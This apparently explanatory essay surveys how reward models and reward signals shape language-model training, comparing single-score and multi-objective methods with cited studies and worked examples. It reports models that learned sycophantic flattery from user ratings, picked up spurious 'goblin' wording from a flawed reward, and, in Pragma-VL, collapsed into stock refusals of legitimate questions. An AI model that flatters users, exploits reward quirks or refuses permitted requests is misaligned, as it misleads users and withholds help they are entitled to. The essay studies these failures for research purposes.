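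As a made-up example, suppose the primary signal gives a candid reply 8 and a flattering one 6, while user ratings give them 4 and 9. If the ratings have a weight of w, the totals are 8 + 4w and 6 + 9w, so the flattering reply wins once w exceeds 0.4. Adding a signal can therefore reverse what training favours even if the original signal stays the same.

A single total makes this kind of trade possible, but I wouldn't blame the total. In the example, it gives the right order for any weight below 0.4. The ratings were also a flawed signal, since they measured whether users liked a reply, and people can like a reply that is bad for them. Keeping the ratings separate would not have changed what they measured.

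OpenAI also didn't test for sycophancy before launch. The results of its automatic tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway and later called this the wrong decision. A score for sycophancy could have exposed the problem before release, no matter how the company combined its rewards in training.

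When training GPT-5, OpenAI added the missing measurement by scoring replies for sycophancy and using the score as a reward signal, according to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). On a fixed set of test conversations, the average sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. In early tests with real users, sycophancy was 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying ones. GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many other ways, so the new signal may not account for the whole drop. OpenAI also has not published a test of the April update with only the user ratings removed, and it described its explanation of that update as an early assessment. Still, a flawed signal with too much influence seems enough to explain the flattery.

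### Where the goblins came from

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that after GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's replies, and "gremlin" 52% more common. Later models used such words even more, usually in metaphors.

OpenAI traced most of the goblin mentions to an optional "Nerdy" personality, whose instructions asked for playful language. It produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's replies but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many per reply as elsewhere. The instructions alone could have explained that, so OpenAI also looked at the training. Researchers used Codex, the company's coding agent, to compare outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs to the same task that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style stood out because it scored the outputs with creatures higher in 76.2% of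 the datasets they checked.

The researchers could find this because they could examine each reward signal separately. The total reward might have shown that creature outputs tended to score well, but not which signal was responsible. The separate scores helped diagnose the problem, although they hadn't prevented it during training.

Separate scores for honesty, helpfulness and playfulness would probably not have prevented this either, because the flaw was inside the Nerdy reward, which already scored a single quality. A reply could score high on it by being playful or by mentioning a goblin. Splitting that reward further would have helped only if someone had thought to measure creature words, and nobody had a reason to before the goblins appeared.

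The comparison also doesn't show exactly what the reward responded to, because outputs with goblins may have been more playful in other ways. A more direct test would replace each goblin with an equally playful metaphor about something else and score the reply again.

Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, studied this kind of leak under controlled conditions. They told a judge model that it loved a certain animal, such as elephants, and had it score lists of invented syllables or numbers that a small student model wrote. The student never saw the judge's instructions, and its lists could not contain the animals' names. To measure the effect, they trained a matching student under a judge told that it loved a different animal. They tried 48 combinations of models, animals and types of list, and had to exclude two. In 17 of the remaining 46, they found clear evidence that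 the two students' preferences had diverged in the direction of their judges' preferences.

The differences between the two judges made up only 0.4% to 4% of their total effect on the scores. When Kim and Choi removed just this part of the reward, in two of the combinations, the transfer disappeared. The shifts were small, though, and the evidence was unclear in most combinations. Their experiment supports the idea that a model can pick up a judge's incidental preference from single scores, and that developers can stop this by correcting the score, without adding more numbers.

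A flawed reward doesn't explain why the model also mentioned goblins more often outside the Nerdy personality. OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, yet mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without those instructions. The model uses the same parameters in both settings, so the habit could carry over. Some of the model's own outputs were also used as training examples for it to imitate, and OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the examples for GPT-5.5. Several separate rewards could have spread the habit in the same way, because the spread depends on how the model generalises and on what its developers do with its outputs.

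OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and it mentioned goblins even more often than its predecessor, although it never had a Nerdy personality. OpenAI had to add an instruction in Codex telling the model not to mention goblins.

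## Does a reward model with several outputs avoid the confusion?

OpenAI could trace the goblins to one reward because it had several reward signals that it could examine separately. A single reward model can also produce several scores. This is the second way the comparison with the eye fails; the first is that the learner has access to the text of each output. A pigment's sensitivity is fixed by its chemistry, and a rod adds up its photons at the first step of vision. A reward model learns what to respond to during training and combines the results into one score only at its last step, so before then it may represent honesty, helpfulness and safety separately. Developers can inspect these intermediate results, or attach extra heads that turn them into separate scores.

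### Features behind a single score

A language model processes text in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 has 32 layers, each with 4,096 activations per token. An ordinary reward model computes its score from the activations in the last layer, often as a weighted sum. Honesty and helpfulness could therefore affect different combinations of activations and still be combined into one score.

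People can rarely match a single activation to a concept. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that rewrites the activations as a combination of a few features from a much larger set:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b)\big), \qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b.$$

Here x is the list of activations, b is an offset, and the two W's are tables of learned weights. The first step computes a strength for every feature, keeps the K strongest and sets the rest to zero. The second step uses those K features to compute x̂, an approximation of x, and training makes x̂ as close to x as possible. Because so few features can be active at once, each tends to represent one recurring pattern, without anyone having to label the patterns in advance.

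Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built a reward model called SARM around such a network. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, they trained an autoencoder on the middle layer, with 65,536 features, of which 192 can be active at once. They then discarded the layers above the middle, attached a head that gives each feature a weight, and trained the head and the remaining layers on ordinary preference pairs. The reward is

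$$r = \sum_i w_i z_i.$$

They named each feature by having GPT-4o describe what the texts that activated it had in common. A feature for calculations and programming had a weight of +0.000801, one for ethical considerations had +0.000706, and one for harmful actions and advice had −0.000877. Suppose the ethics feature has a strength of 1,000 in one reply, which adds 0.706 to the reward. A strength of about 881 on the calculation feature would add the same amount to another reply's reward. The two rewards could be equal, but anyone looking at the features could see that different ones had contributed to each.

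The names are only approximate. One example text for "ethical considerations" is a routine invitation to ask more questions, and one for "derogatory and offensive" is a mild joke about sausages.

Zhang and colleagues also picked the feature most closely associated with safe responses and multiplied its weight by a constant. Rewards rose for good responses to safety-related prompts and hardly changed for anything else. Part of this follows from the formula, since changing a weight can't affect the reward for a response in which the feature is inactive. But the result also shows that the feature was active mainly where it should have been.

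SARM didn't lose accuracy by being easier to inspect. On RewardBench 2, which tests whether reward models score good responses above bad ones, it scored 73.6, compared with 71.8 for Skywork, a conventional single-head model built on a Llama of the same original size. Smaller versions scored 62.5 and 64.2. Replacing the trained autoencoder with a random layer of equal size lowered the score from 73.6 to 68.4, so the trained features were useful.

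SARM had the autoencoder built in, so it can't show what an ordinary reward model contains. Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, tested that more directly. They first trained two conventional reward models, with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, on about 102,000 safety-related preference pairs. Only then did they train autoencoders with 16,384 features on the models' activations. To find the features related to safety, they compared preferred and rejected responses:

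$$s_i = \frac{h_i^+ - h_i^-}{h_i^+ + h_i^- + C}.$$

Here h⁺ and h⁻ are a feature's total strength in the preferred and the rejected responses, and C is a constant that stops rarely active features from getting extreme scores. If a feature totals 300 in preferred responses and 100 in rejected ones, and C is 100, its score is 200/500 = 0.4. GPT-4o then rated how relevant the highest-scoring features were to safety, and the researchers kept 32 with the top rating. In a separate check of 500 random features, people gave the same rating as GPT-4o more than 80% of the time.

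The top feature again shows that the descriptions can be misleading. GPT-4o described it as capturing content that promotes harm, but its score was +0.59, so it was more active in the responses people preferred. Perhaps it responds when a reply mentions a harm while refusing a request.

Shi and colleagues used the 32 features to give each training pair a safety score, removed the 4% of pairs with the lowest scores and retrained the reward models. Accuracy on a safety test rose from 92.3% to 94.2% for the smaller model and from 94.9% to 96.5% for the larger one. Removing a random 4% instead gave 93.0% and 94.3%. Reversing the labels of high-scoring pairs damaged safety judgements much more than judgements of ordinary chat. A model with one output can evidently contain features for safety that are partly separate from those for general quality, but a policy trained on that output still receives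 only the total.

### What one reward would teach by itself

It isn't obvious why a network trained to produce one number should keep anything separate. Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues (2026), in *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization*, analysed mathematically how a small network learns a reward of the form

$$r^*(x) = \sigma^*\big(\langle \theta^*, x\rangle\big).$$

Here x is a list of random numbers that describes an output, θ* is a hidden set of weights, and the angle brackets mean a weighted sum. The curve σ* converts that sum into a reward. This is a single-index model, so called because the reward depends on only one combination of the inputs. It has the same form as the rod's response, f(Q).

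They proved that a constant fraction of the network's neurons come to line up with the hidden weights, provided that training doesn't concentrate too heavily on the highest rewards. In their analysis, an example with reward y counts in proportion to e^(y/β), where β is the temperature. At a temperature of 1, an example with a reward of 2 counts about 7 times as much as one with a reward of 0. At 0.25, it counts nearly 3,000 times as much, and a few lucky examples can dominate training before the network has found the right combination. The lowest safe temperature doesn't depend on how many numbers describe each output.

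For the business-plan replies, the hidden combination would be honesty plus half of helpfulness. A neuron that measured this combination could predict every reward without representing honesty on its own. The theorem therefore shows when a network finds the combination, but gives no reason to expect the network to find the separate values in it. If the reward were instead the lower of the two scores, no single combination would be enough to predict it, but Higuchi and colleagues leave rewards that depend on several combinations to future work.

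The network in the theorem starts from random weights, but real reward models start as language models, which have already learned from a lot of text to tell a refusal from a calculation. The separate features probably come mostly from that pretraining.

### Extra heads before 2025

Developers have been separating scores for several years. For Llama 2, released in 2023, Meta trained two separate reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety. For each reply, the policy received the safety score if the prompt was a known safety prompt or the safety score fell below a low threshold, and otherwise the helpfulness score. This rule deliberately left some confusion in the reward, because two equally helpful replies to an ordinary prompt got the same reward even if one was safer, as long as both safety scores were above the threshold.

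Reward models trained on human choices often give higher scores to long answers, so policies learn to write more without improving the content. *ODIN* (2024) addresses this by training two heads on the same preference data, with a loss designed to push the effect of length into one head and quality into the other. The policy is then trained on the quality head alone, so it still receives a single number, but with the effect of length removed. Suppose a padded answer gets 3 for quality and 2 for length, and a concise one gets 4 and 0. An ordinary reward model that added these would score the padded answer higher, 5 to 4, while ODIN would score the concise one higher, 4 to 3. The method works best for unwanted features that are as easy to measure as length.

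ArmoRM, the reward model in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024), scores 19 attributes. Its developers took an existing single-score reward model, froze it and fitted a linear layer that reads the attributes from its activations. That this worked at all is further evidence that a model trained on one score contains more than one kind of information. A second network, called a gate, reads the prompt and decides how much each attribute should count:

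$$r(x,y) = \sum_k g_k(x)\, s_k(x,y).$$

Here s_k is the score for attribute k, and g_k is its weight for the prompt x. The weight on correctness can be higher for a question about medication than for a request for a limerick. But the weights depend only on the prompt, and GRPO compares replies to the same prompt. So within each comparison, ArmoRM's reward is a weighted sum with fixed weights, and replies with different attribute scores can still tie.

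The extra heads may change how a model reaches its judgement. *reward-lens* (2026) measured how the gap between a better and a worse response grows from layer to layer. In the single-head Skywork model, the gap reached half its final size about 90% of the way through the layers, whichever quality distinguished the responses. In ArmoRM, it reached that point earlier on average, but the depth varied much more from pair to pair. *reward-lens* attributes the difference to ArmoRM's several objectives and gate, but the two models were also built on different versions of Llama 3 and trained differently. Despite its 19 attributes, ArmoRM scored 66.5 on RewardBench 2 in Zhang and colleagues' comparison, about 5 points below Skywork.

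### Five scores and their average

In *Multi-Head ProbeRM*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a model that scores each response from 1 to 5 for accuracy, compliance with instructions, clarity, coverage and fidelity to the context. The reward is the plain average of the five scores, a simpler rule than ArmoRM's gate. The team trained versions with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters as ordinary single-score reward models, froze them, and then fitted five linear heads to scores from two larger AI models.

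Someone reading the five scores can tell apart answers with the same average and give accuracy more weight without collecting new labels. A policy trained on the average can do neither. More channels are of limited use unless something compares them, as with the mantis shrimp's 12 types of receptor.

The experiments also separate the effect of extra heads from that of extra labels. The table gives average accuracy on four response-ranking tests.

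| Reward model | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Original single score, trained on preferences | 61.25% | 62.46% |
| One new head, trained on the average of the five scores | 65.85% | 66.98% |
| Five new heads, averaged afterwards | 66.02% | 68.06% |

Most of the improvement came with the first new head, which learned from the AI models' scores and had access to activations from six layers. Going from one new head to five added only 0.17 and 1.08 percentage points. When the researchers skipped the preference training and fitted the five heads to the original language models, accuracy was 64.68% and 66.00%. This supports the idea that most of the information was already in the language models before they were trained as reward models.

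Wang and colleagues tested whether each head measured the quality it was named after. They took 200 good responses and had an AI model damage one quality at a time, and people checked and corrected the edits. For each kind of edit, the matching score fell the most on average, but the other scores fell too. The table shows the average falls for two of the five kinds of edit.

| Edit | Accuracy | Compliance | Clarity | Coverage | Fidelity | Reward (average) |
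|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less accurate | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Less clear | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.73 |

The five heads have equal weights, yet making a response unclear lowered its reward about seven times as much as making it inaccurate. Some of this difference may be because the clarity edits were more severe. But equal weights don't guarantee that the five qualities will have equal influence.

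### A single head that failed in training

Wang and colleagues tested rankings and did not train a policy. Wen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Pragma-VL*, did both, for a model that answers questions about images. GPT-4o scored responses from −2 to 2 for helpfulness and for harmlessness, and chose weights to suit each question, from helpfulness alone for innocent questions to harmlessness alone for dangerous ones. The researchers compared three ways to learn the weighted score:

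- Single: one head learns the weighted score directly.
- Sequential: two heads learn helpfulness and harmlessness first. The researchers then freeze them and train a small network to combine their outputs.
- Parallel: heads for helpfulness, harmlessness and the weighted score all learn together on top of one shared network.

They then used each reward model to train a policy with GRPO. The second column shows how often the weighted score was higher for the better of two responses whose labelled scores differed by at least 2. The win rates come from one benchmark judged by GPT-4o, and 50% means the policy did no better or worse than the original model.

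| Reward model | Picks the better response | Helpfulness win rate | Harmlessness win rate | Attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 50.0% | 50.0% | 48.8% |
| Single | 79.1% | 13.9% | 29.1% | 37.3% |
| Sequential | 85.5% | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.5% |
| Parallel | 96.3% | 62.7% | 67.9% | 31.7% |

The policy trained with the single head learned to give stock refusals to both dangerous and legitimate questions. This made it harder to attack than the original model, but nearly useless.

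A reward model that is right 79% of the time can do this because training pushes the policy towards whatever the reward model overrates. In Higuchi and colleagues' analysis, a fully trained policy multiplies each output's original probability by e^(r/β) and rescales. If the original model gives a stock refusal 1% of the time, and the reward model scores that refusal 5 points above everything else, refusals would rise to about 60% of outputs at a temperature (β) of 1.

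All three policies learned from one number per reply. The parallel design combines the values inside the reward model, and GRPO uses only the resulting weighted score. The parallel design's success must therefore come from learning a better score rather than from giving the policy more numbers.

Several details suggest that single heads don't generally collapse this way. This one learned only from combined scores, while the parallel model also learned from the separate scores for helpfulness and harmlessness. That was a serious handicap because the weights changed with the question. Under GPT-4o's instructions, an unexplained refusal gets −1 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness, so its combined score is −1 for an innocent question and 0 for a dangerous one. A single head has to learn both the scores and the weights from such totals alone. ProbeRM's single new head had fixed weights to learn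 and did nearly as well as five heads. Skywork also has one head and ranks responses well.

The parallel policy also had an earlier stage of training that taught it to notice risks in images. Its win rates without that stage were 58.5% and 65.1%, so the stage can't explain most of the gap. But the comparison covers only one base model, and a single head trained on better labels might have avoided the collapse.

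Wen and colleagues offer a proof that the parallel design always has a lower expected error. The proof calculates the total information available to the parallel model by adding the information in the combined scores to the information in the separate ones. This is a good argument for collecting separate labels. But the claim that the error is always strictly lower depends on the extra labels adding information about every parameter, which the proof infers from the scores being positively correlated. Positive correlation doesn't guarantee this, because two identical sets of scores are positively correlated even though the second adds no information.

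A developer could instead pass the helpfulness and harmlessness scores to the training algorithm separately. GDPO would still merge them into one advantage, and the developer would need constrained training to use one of the scores as a limit.

### What the labels leave out

Someone has to choose what each output head is trained on. Wang and colleagues derived ProbeRM's five qualities from 70 preference pairs about general topics, and none of them scores harm separately, so two responses can match on all five even if one is more dangerous.

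Developers can sometimes add a measurement without collecting more human labels. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) gave reward models four extra inputs: the response's length, whether it was a refusal, a toxicity score and its similarity to the prompt. Across ten models, a standard measure of how well scores separate preferred from rejected responses rose from below 0.74 to as much as 0.84, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This helps only with qualities that a program can already measure. Sparse autoencoders can reveal features that nobody thought to measure, perhaps including a preference for mentions of goblins, but someone still has to notice the feature and decide whether it matters.

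Labels for different values can also be too similar. If every helpful response in the data is also honest, two heads can learn the same thing. Even when the labels differ a little, the heads' errors can hide the difference. Suppose honesty and helpfulness labels usually differ by 0.2 points, and each head has a typical error of 0.3. If the errors are independent, the difference between the heads has a typical error of about 0.42, or about twice the real difference.

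Some of the similarity may come from the rater. In a halo effect, a rater's overall impression of something influences their ratings of its specific qualities. AI raters have a version of this. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), adding a sentence saying that a famous investor or entrepreneur backed a business model shifted an AI's annotations by 12 to 13 percentage points.

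*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) looked for halo effects in 12 AI judges that scored several traits of student essays. The raw correlations between trait scores were 0.48 to 0.79, but the paper warns that most of this correlation is real, because students who organise an essay well usually write good sentences too. After a statistical adjustment for that, the correlations averaged 0.26 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49. Human raters had almost none on one set of essays and about 0.26 on another. The average AI judge was therefore no better than the human raters on the second set, and some were considerably worse.

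ProbeRM's accuracy score fell by 0.63 when responses were edited to be less clear, about four times as much as when they were edited to be less accurate. A difference in the severity of the edits may explain part of this. The AI judges that the heads learned from may also have marked unclear answers down on everything, or the accuracy head may have come to rely on clear writing because accurate answers usually have it. Averaging two judges, as Wang and colleagues did, reduces errors that the judges make independently, but all five heads would still learn any such bias that both judges share.

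## Can training use more than one number?

A developer who has separate scores for honesty and helpfulness could give both to the training algorithm without adding them up. For an ordinary policy, this makes no difference. Each score gives the reply its own advantage, but both advantages multiply the same gradient:

$$A_1 \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) + A_2 \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = (A_1 + A_2)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

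An advantage of +3 for honesty and −1 for helpfulness therefore has the same effect on the model as −1 and +3, or as a single advantage of +2. To keep the scores distinct, training must do something more, such as adjusting each score's weight during training, giving each score its own parameters, telling the policy which weights apply, or using written criticism.

### A floor instead of a weight

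People often think of a value as a limit. They may want the most helpful replies possible, provided that average honesty stays at or above some floor, c. Constrained training usually pursues such a goal by alternating two steps. The first trains the policy on the reward

$$r = r_{\text{help}} + \lambda\, r_{\text{honest}},$$

and the second adjusts the multiplier λ:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(c - J_{\text{honest}})\big).$$

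Here J_honest is the policy's current average honesty, and η is a step size. The first formula is a weighted sum, so the multiplier is the weight on honesty. The second formula raises that weight when honesty is below the floor and lowers it when honesty is above it.

In the business-plan example, the blunt reply scores 9 for honesty and 2 for helpfulness, and the launch schedule scores 5 and 10. Suppose the floor for average honesty is 7. With λ at 0, the policy learns to write launch schedules, so average honesty is 5 and λ starts to rise. The blunt reply's combined score is 2 + 9λ and the schedule's is 10 + 5λ, so the blunt reply scores higher once λ passes 2. Average honesty then rises above 7, and λ falls again. If training goes well, λ stays around 2 and the policy writes each reply about half the time, for an average honesty of 7 and an average helpfulness of 6.

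As with the safety limit, no fixed weight reliably produces this mixture, because even a weight of exactly 2 gives every mixture the same score. An adjustable weight can keep the policy near the right mixture because it changes with the policy's average honesty, which the reward for a single reply can't reflect.

The developer also doesn't have to guess the weight, λ, beforehand. Its final value is how much average helpfulness falls for each point the honesty floor rises. Raising the floor from 7 to 8 would require three blunt replies for every schedule, which would lower average helpfulness from 6 to 4. That 2-point loss equals λ.

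Dai, Pan and colleagues brought this approach to language models in *Safe RLHF* (2023). They trained one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm, then maximised average helpfulness while using a multiplier to keep average harm below a limit.

The choice of limit sets the trade-off, so it needs some care. Scores learned from comparisons have no natural zero, so a floor of 7 is meaningless until someone decides which replies are acceptable. If the floor is higher than any reply can reach, λ keeps growing until helpfulness hardly counts. A floor on the average also allows half the business owners to get a reply that scores only 5 for honesty. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* adds that constrained methods are often unstable in practice, which is unsurprising when the weight and the policy keep changing in response to each other.

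### A policy for each value

Developers can also train a separate copy of the model on each value and combine the copies afterwards. Rewarded soups, a method from 2023, averages the copies' parameters in whatever proportions a user wants. If a parameter is 0.2 in the honesty copy and 0.6 in the helpfulness copy, a user who weights honesty at 75% and helpfulness at 25% gets a model in which that parameter is 0.3.

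Each copy still learns from one number per reply, but the numbers for honesty and helpfulness never change the same parameters. The weakness is that nobody trains the merged model. Lee, Cho and Park (2026) point out in *Which Preferences to Train On?* that the method assumes mixing parameters also mixes behaviour.

PRISM, the method in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, combines predictions instead. It trains one policy for each reward, plus a "negative" policy that learns to produce replies that do badly on any of them. All of these policies share one language model, and each has its own learned prefix, a short list of numbers that the model reads along with the prompt. To choose the next token, PRISM combines the policies' logits, the scores a model gives to possible tokens before it converts them to probabilities:

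$$z^* = \sum_k \alpha_k z_k - \gamma z^-.$$

Here z_k comes from the policy for reward k and z⁻ from the negative policy. The weights α_k and γ set how much each policy counts, and the sum of the α_k minus γ must equal 1.

Suppose the next word in a reply about a business plan is either "risky" or "promising". The honesty policy gives "risky" a logit 2 higher than "promising", while the helpfulness policy and the negative policy each give it a logit 1 lower. With weights of 0.6 for honesty, 0.5 for helpfulness and 0.1 for the negative policy, whose logits are subtracted, "risky" leads by 1.2 − 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.8 and has a 69% chance. Changing the first two weights to 0.2 and 0.9 lowers the chance to 40% without retraining.

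PRISM uses more than one number in its updates. A reply gets a separate advantage for each reward, and each advantage multiplies a different gradient because the model makes different predictions with each prefix. Two replies with the same total can therefore change the model differently, even if their text is the same. But the policies share most of their parameters, so their updates can interfere with each other.

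The benefit of PRISM varied a lot between models. On science questions, with rewards for accuracy and format, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B reached an overall score of 62.7 with PRISM and 45.0 with GDPO, which normalises each reward separately before adding them. Most of the gain came from format. On the harder of two tests, the model used the correct format 81% of the time with PRISM, compared with 28% for the best alternative, but its accuracy was 33% compared with 31%. For Qwen2.5-3B, the overall scores were 69.3 with PRISM and 68.7 with GDPO. PRISM also has a reported lead of 8 points on Qwen2.5-1.5B, but the paper's component scores imply a lead of less than 3.

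An experiment on tool calling tested the separation more directly by replacing the separate positive policies with a single shared one, which lowered accuracy from 36.2% to 34.4%. PRISM's clearer advantage may be that people can change the trade-off after training. Raising the weight on correctness, format or length improved the corresponding measure each time. However, PRISM needs extra computation because every policy has to process every token.

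### A policy that reads the weights

A single policy can also learn to follow different weights stated in its prompt. In MAESTRO, a method Lee and colleagues introduced in October 2026, a prompt might begin "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful". The reward is then 0.8 times the harmlessness score plus 0.2 times the helpfulness score, so the same reply can receive different rewards under different instructions.

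Each update still relies on one number, but the weights used to calculate it change, and the prompt includes the current weights. Similarly, an animal with one photopigment could learn about colour by sliding a filter in front of its eye, if it knew when the filter was in place.

Lee and colleagues asked a trained model which animals someone could hunt for fun. With all the weight on helpfulness, it listed deer, ducks and other game. With equal weights, it also advised checking local laws and getting a licence. With all the weight on harmlessness, it refused to answer.

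Training can't cover every possible set of weights equally well, and it is hard to know beforehand which ones need the most practice. Lee and colleagues tried three fixed ways of choosing them. The one that favoured even mixtures worked best of the three for harmlessness and helpfulness, but worst for humour and helpfulness. MAESTRO therefore treats the choice as a contest:

$$\max_\theta \min_\alpha \; \mathbb{E}_{w \sim \mathrm{Dir}(\alpha)}\big[\,w \cdot J(\theta, w)\,\big].$$

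Here w is a set of weights, J(θ, w) lists the policy's average scores when it is given those weights, and Dir(α) is a probability distribution over sets of weights that add up to 1. Training alternates between shifting this distribution towards weights on which the policy performs badly and improving the policy on weights drawn from the distribution.

On one task, training MAESTRO took 9 hours of processor time, compared with 19 for rewarded soups and 102 for training eleven policies with different fixed weights. MAESTRO's trade-offs were at least as good as those of the eleven policies. This suggests that one network can learn many trade-offs without much loss, at least for two or three objectives.

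The user sets the trade-off, but can only choose among weighted sums. If no weighted sum favours a particular balanced reply, no choice of weights will reliably produce it. Letting users choose also makes more sense for humour than for safety, since they could set harmlessness to 0%. A developer could limit the range, but would then be setting part of the trade-off for everyone.

### A reward model for each teacher

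Training may have to distinguish between values held by different people. If one teacher prefers faster simulated robots and another prefers calmer ones, pooling their choices can hide the disagreement, as it does with any evenly split group of raters.

In LEMUR, Adikari and colleagues avoid this by training a separate reward model for each teacher. They then train a set of policies, each on a different weighted sum of the teachers' rewards, and let people choose the policy that suits them. Each policy learns from a single number, so the separation between the teachers' preferences comes from having several reward models and several policies.

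In four simulated control tasks, LEMUR came closer than any other method to the performance of a version trained on the teachers' true rewards. Methods that pooled the teachers' choices or averaged their rewards made almost no progress. However, Adikari and colleagues judged each method by its best policy for each teacher, which favours a method with six policies over one with a single policy.

A fairer comparison is with another six-policy method, which trained one reward model on pooled feedback. The researchers scored each set of policies by hypervolume, which combines quality and variety in one number. LEMUR scored clearly higher on one task and about the same on the other three. Most of the teachers were computer programs. In a small test with people, two members of the research team each judged 200 pairs of video clips, and the resulting policies differed visibly in speed and effort.

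Choosing a policy after training works well if each teacher can have their own robot, but if they have to share one, they still need to agree on its policy.

### Adding values one at a time

STAGE, from August 2026, keeps objectives apart in time. Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *STAGE*, started with 15 criteria for a good reply, including accuracy, candour, creativity and ethical compliance. A large language model scored the replies during training. The researchers compared three ways to use its judgements:

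- The judge considered all 15 criteria and gave one overall score.
- The judge gave 15 separate scores, and training used their average.
- The judge gave 15 separate scores, but training started with one and gradually added the others.

The staged version first used a short trial run to estimate which criteria were hardest to improve. Training began with the hardest and kept earlier criteria as others were added. It moved to the next stage when recent scores on all the current criteria were close to their best for that stage, or after 100 steps, whichever came first. The table shows the average over 16 benchmark measures, as judged by a different AI model.

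| Training | Qwen3-0.6B | Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.8 | 52.4 |
| One overall score | 39.3 | 57.6 |
| Fifteen scores, averaged | 39.2 | 56.7 |
| Criteria added in stages | 44.8 | 62.9 |

Averaging 15 scores was no better than asking for one. Staged training did better, but nearly all of its lead came from two OR-Bench measures, which test whether models can refuse dangerous requests without also refusing harmless ones that look dangerous. On the other 14 measures, the Qwen model averaged 40.3 with staged training and 40.7 with the single score, while Llama averaged about 1 point higher with staged training.

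This could still be a valuable improvement, because OR-Bench tests a direct conflict between safety and helpfulness. But it may not come from the staging. The staged version also used a different formula for combining the scores, which gives more weight to whichever criteria a reply does worst on:

$$R = \sum_i w_i r_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{1-r_i}}{\sum_j e^{1-r_j}}.$$

With two criteria, a reply that scores 1 on one and 0 on the other gets a reward of 0.27, while a reply that scores 0.5 on both gets 0.5. A plain average would give both replies 0.5. The new formula therefore favours balanced scores, although it still produces one number.

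Full STAGE scored 89 and 64 on the two OR-Bench measures. A version that kept this formula but dropped the ordering by difficulty and the tests for when to move on scored 88 and 51, while training on one overall score reached 54 and 5. Tong and colleagues have not tested the formula with all 15 criteria active from the start, which would show how much it matters when each criterion becomes active. Their results come from single runs with AI judges and no human raters.

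STAGE trains on one reward per reply at every step. Its developers set the trade-off through the criteria and the formula, and perhaps also through the order. Helpfulness and ethical compliance were among the easiest criteria to improve, so the policy trained on them for the shortest time.

### What a critique adds

A wrong answer to a maths problem usually gets a reward of 0, whether the model misread the question or made an arithmetic error in the last line. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue in *STRIDE* that this is a basic weakness of scalar rewards. There are far more ways to go wrong than scores, so different errors must share a score. This aliasing is among errors rather than values, and it means the learner can't tell from the score where the mistake was.

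The model has the text of its answer, and over many attempts it may learn which steps tend to lead to failure. A critique can identify the mistake after one attempt, but it is difficult to turn that critique into a change in the model's parameters.

Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), which Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, does this by using the model as its own teacher. The model first answers a question and receives feedback. It then processes the same answer again with the feedback in its prompt, and training compares the probabilities it gives to each token before and after:

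$$A_t = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, f, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

Here f is the feedback, y_t is the token at position t, and y_{<t} is the text before it. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for a function that returns the numbers from 1 to n. The model writes code that includes n, and the feedback is "Don't include n." If the feedback cuts the probability of a token in the faulty part from 0.8 to 0.08, that token gets an advantage of about −2.3. A token whose probability doesn't change gets 0. SDPO also calculates advantages for other tokens the model could have written at each position, so it can make a correction more likely even if the model never wrote it.

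A critic might complain that the launch schedule in one reply to the business plan hides the flaw, and that the blunt reply offers no next steps. Even if both replies had received a reward of 10, SDPO would probably change the opening of the first and the ending of the second.

Using error messages and failed tests as feedback, SDPO brought an 8-billion-parameter model to 48.8% accuracy on recent programming-contest problems, compared with 41.2% for GRPO. SDPO reached GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many attempts. When Hübotter and colleagues averaged SDPO's advantages into one number per answer, the method did worse than full SDPO but still beat GRPO, so the gain came partly from better information in the number and partly from having more numbers.

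*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests two other ways to learn from critiques. In the first, the model revises its answer after reading a critique, and training then makes the revised answer more likely when the model sees only the original question. Each update is scaled by the revision's advantage, which is its reward minus the average reward of the first attempts. If a quarter of the first attempts were right, a correct revision gets an advantage of 0.75, even if every other revision was also correct. The update still uses one number per answer, but the critique changes which answer it reinforces.

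In the second method, the model also learns to predict the critique. This part of training needs no reward, because each word of the critique is a training target. The table compares both methods with GRPO. Scores are percentages, except for the stories, which an AI judge rated out of 10.

| Task | GRPO | Learning from revisions | Predicting critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles about liars and truth-tellers | 37 | 80 | 88 |
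| Maths problems (MATH-500) | 53 | 55 | 57 |
| Short stories | 6.8 | 8.8 | 8.4 |

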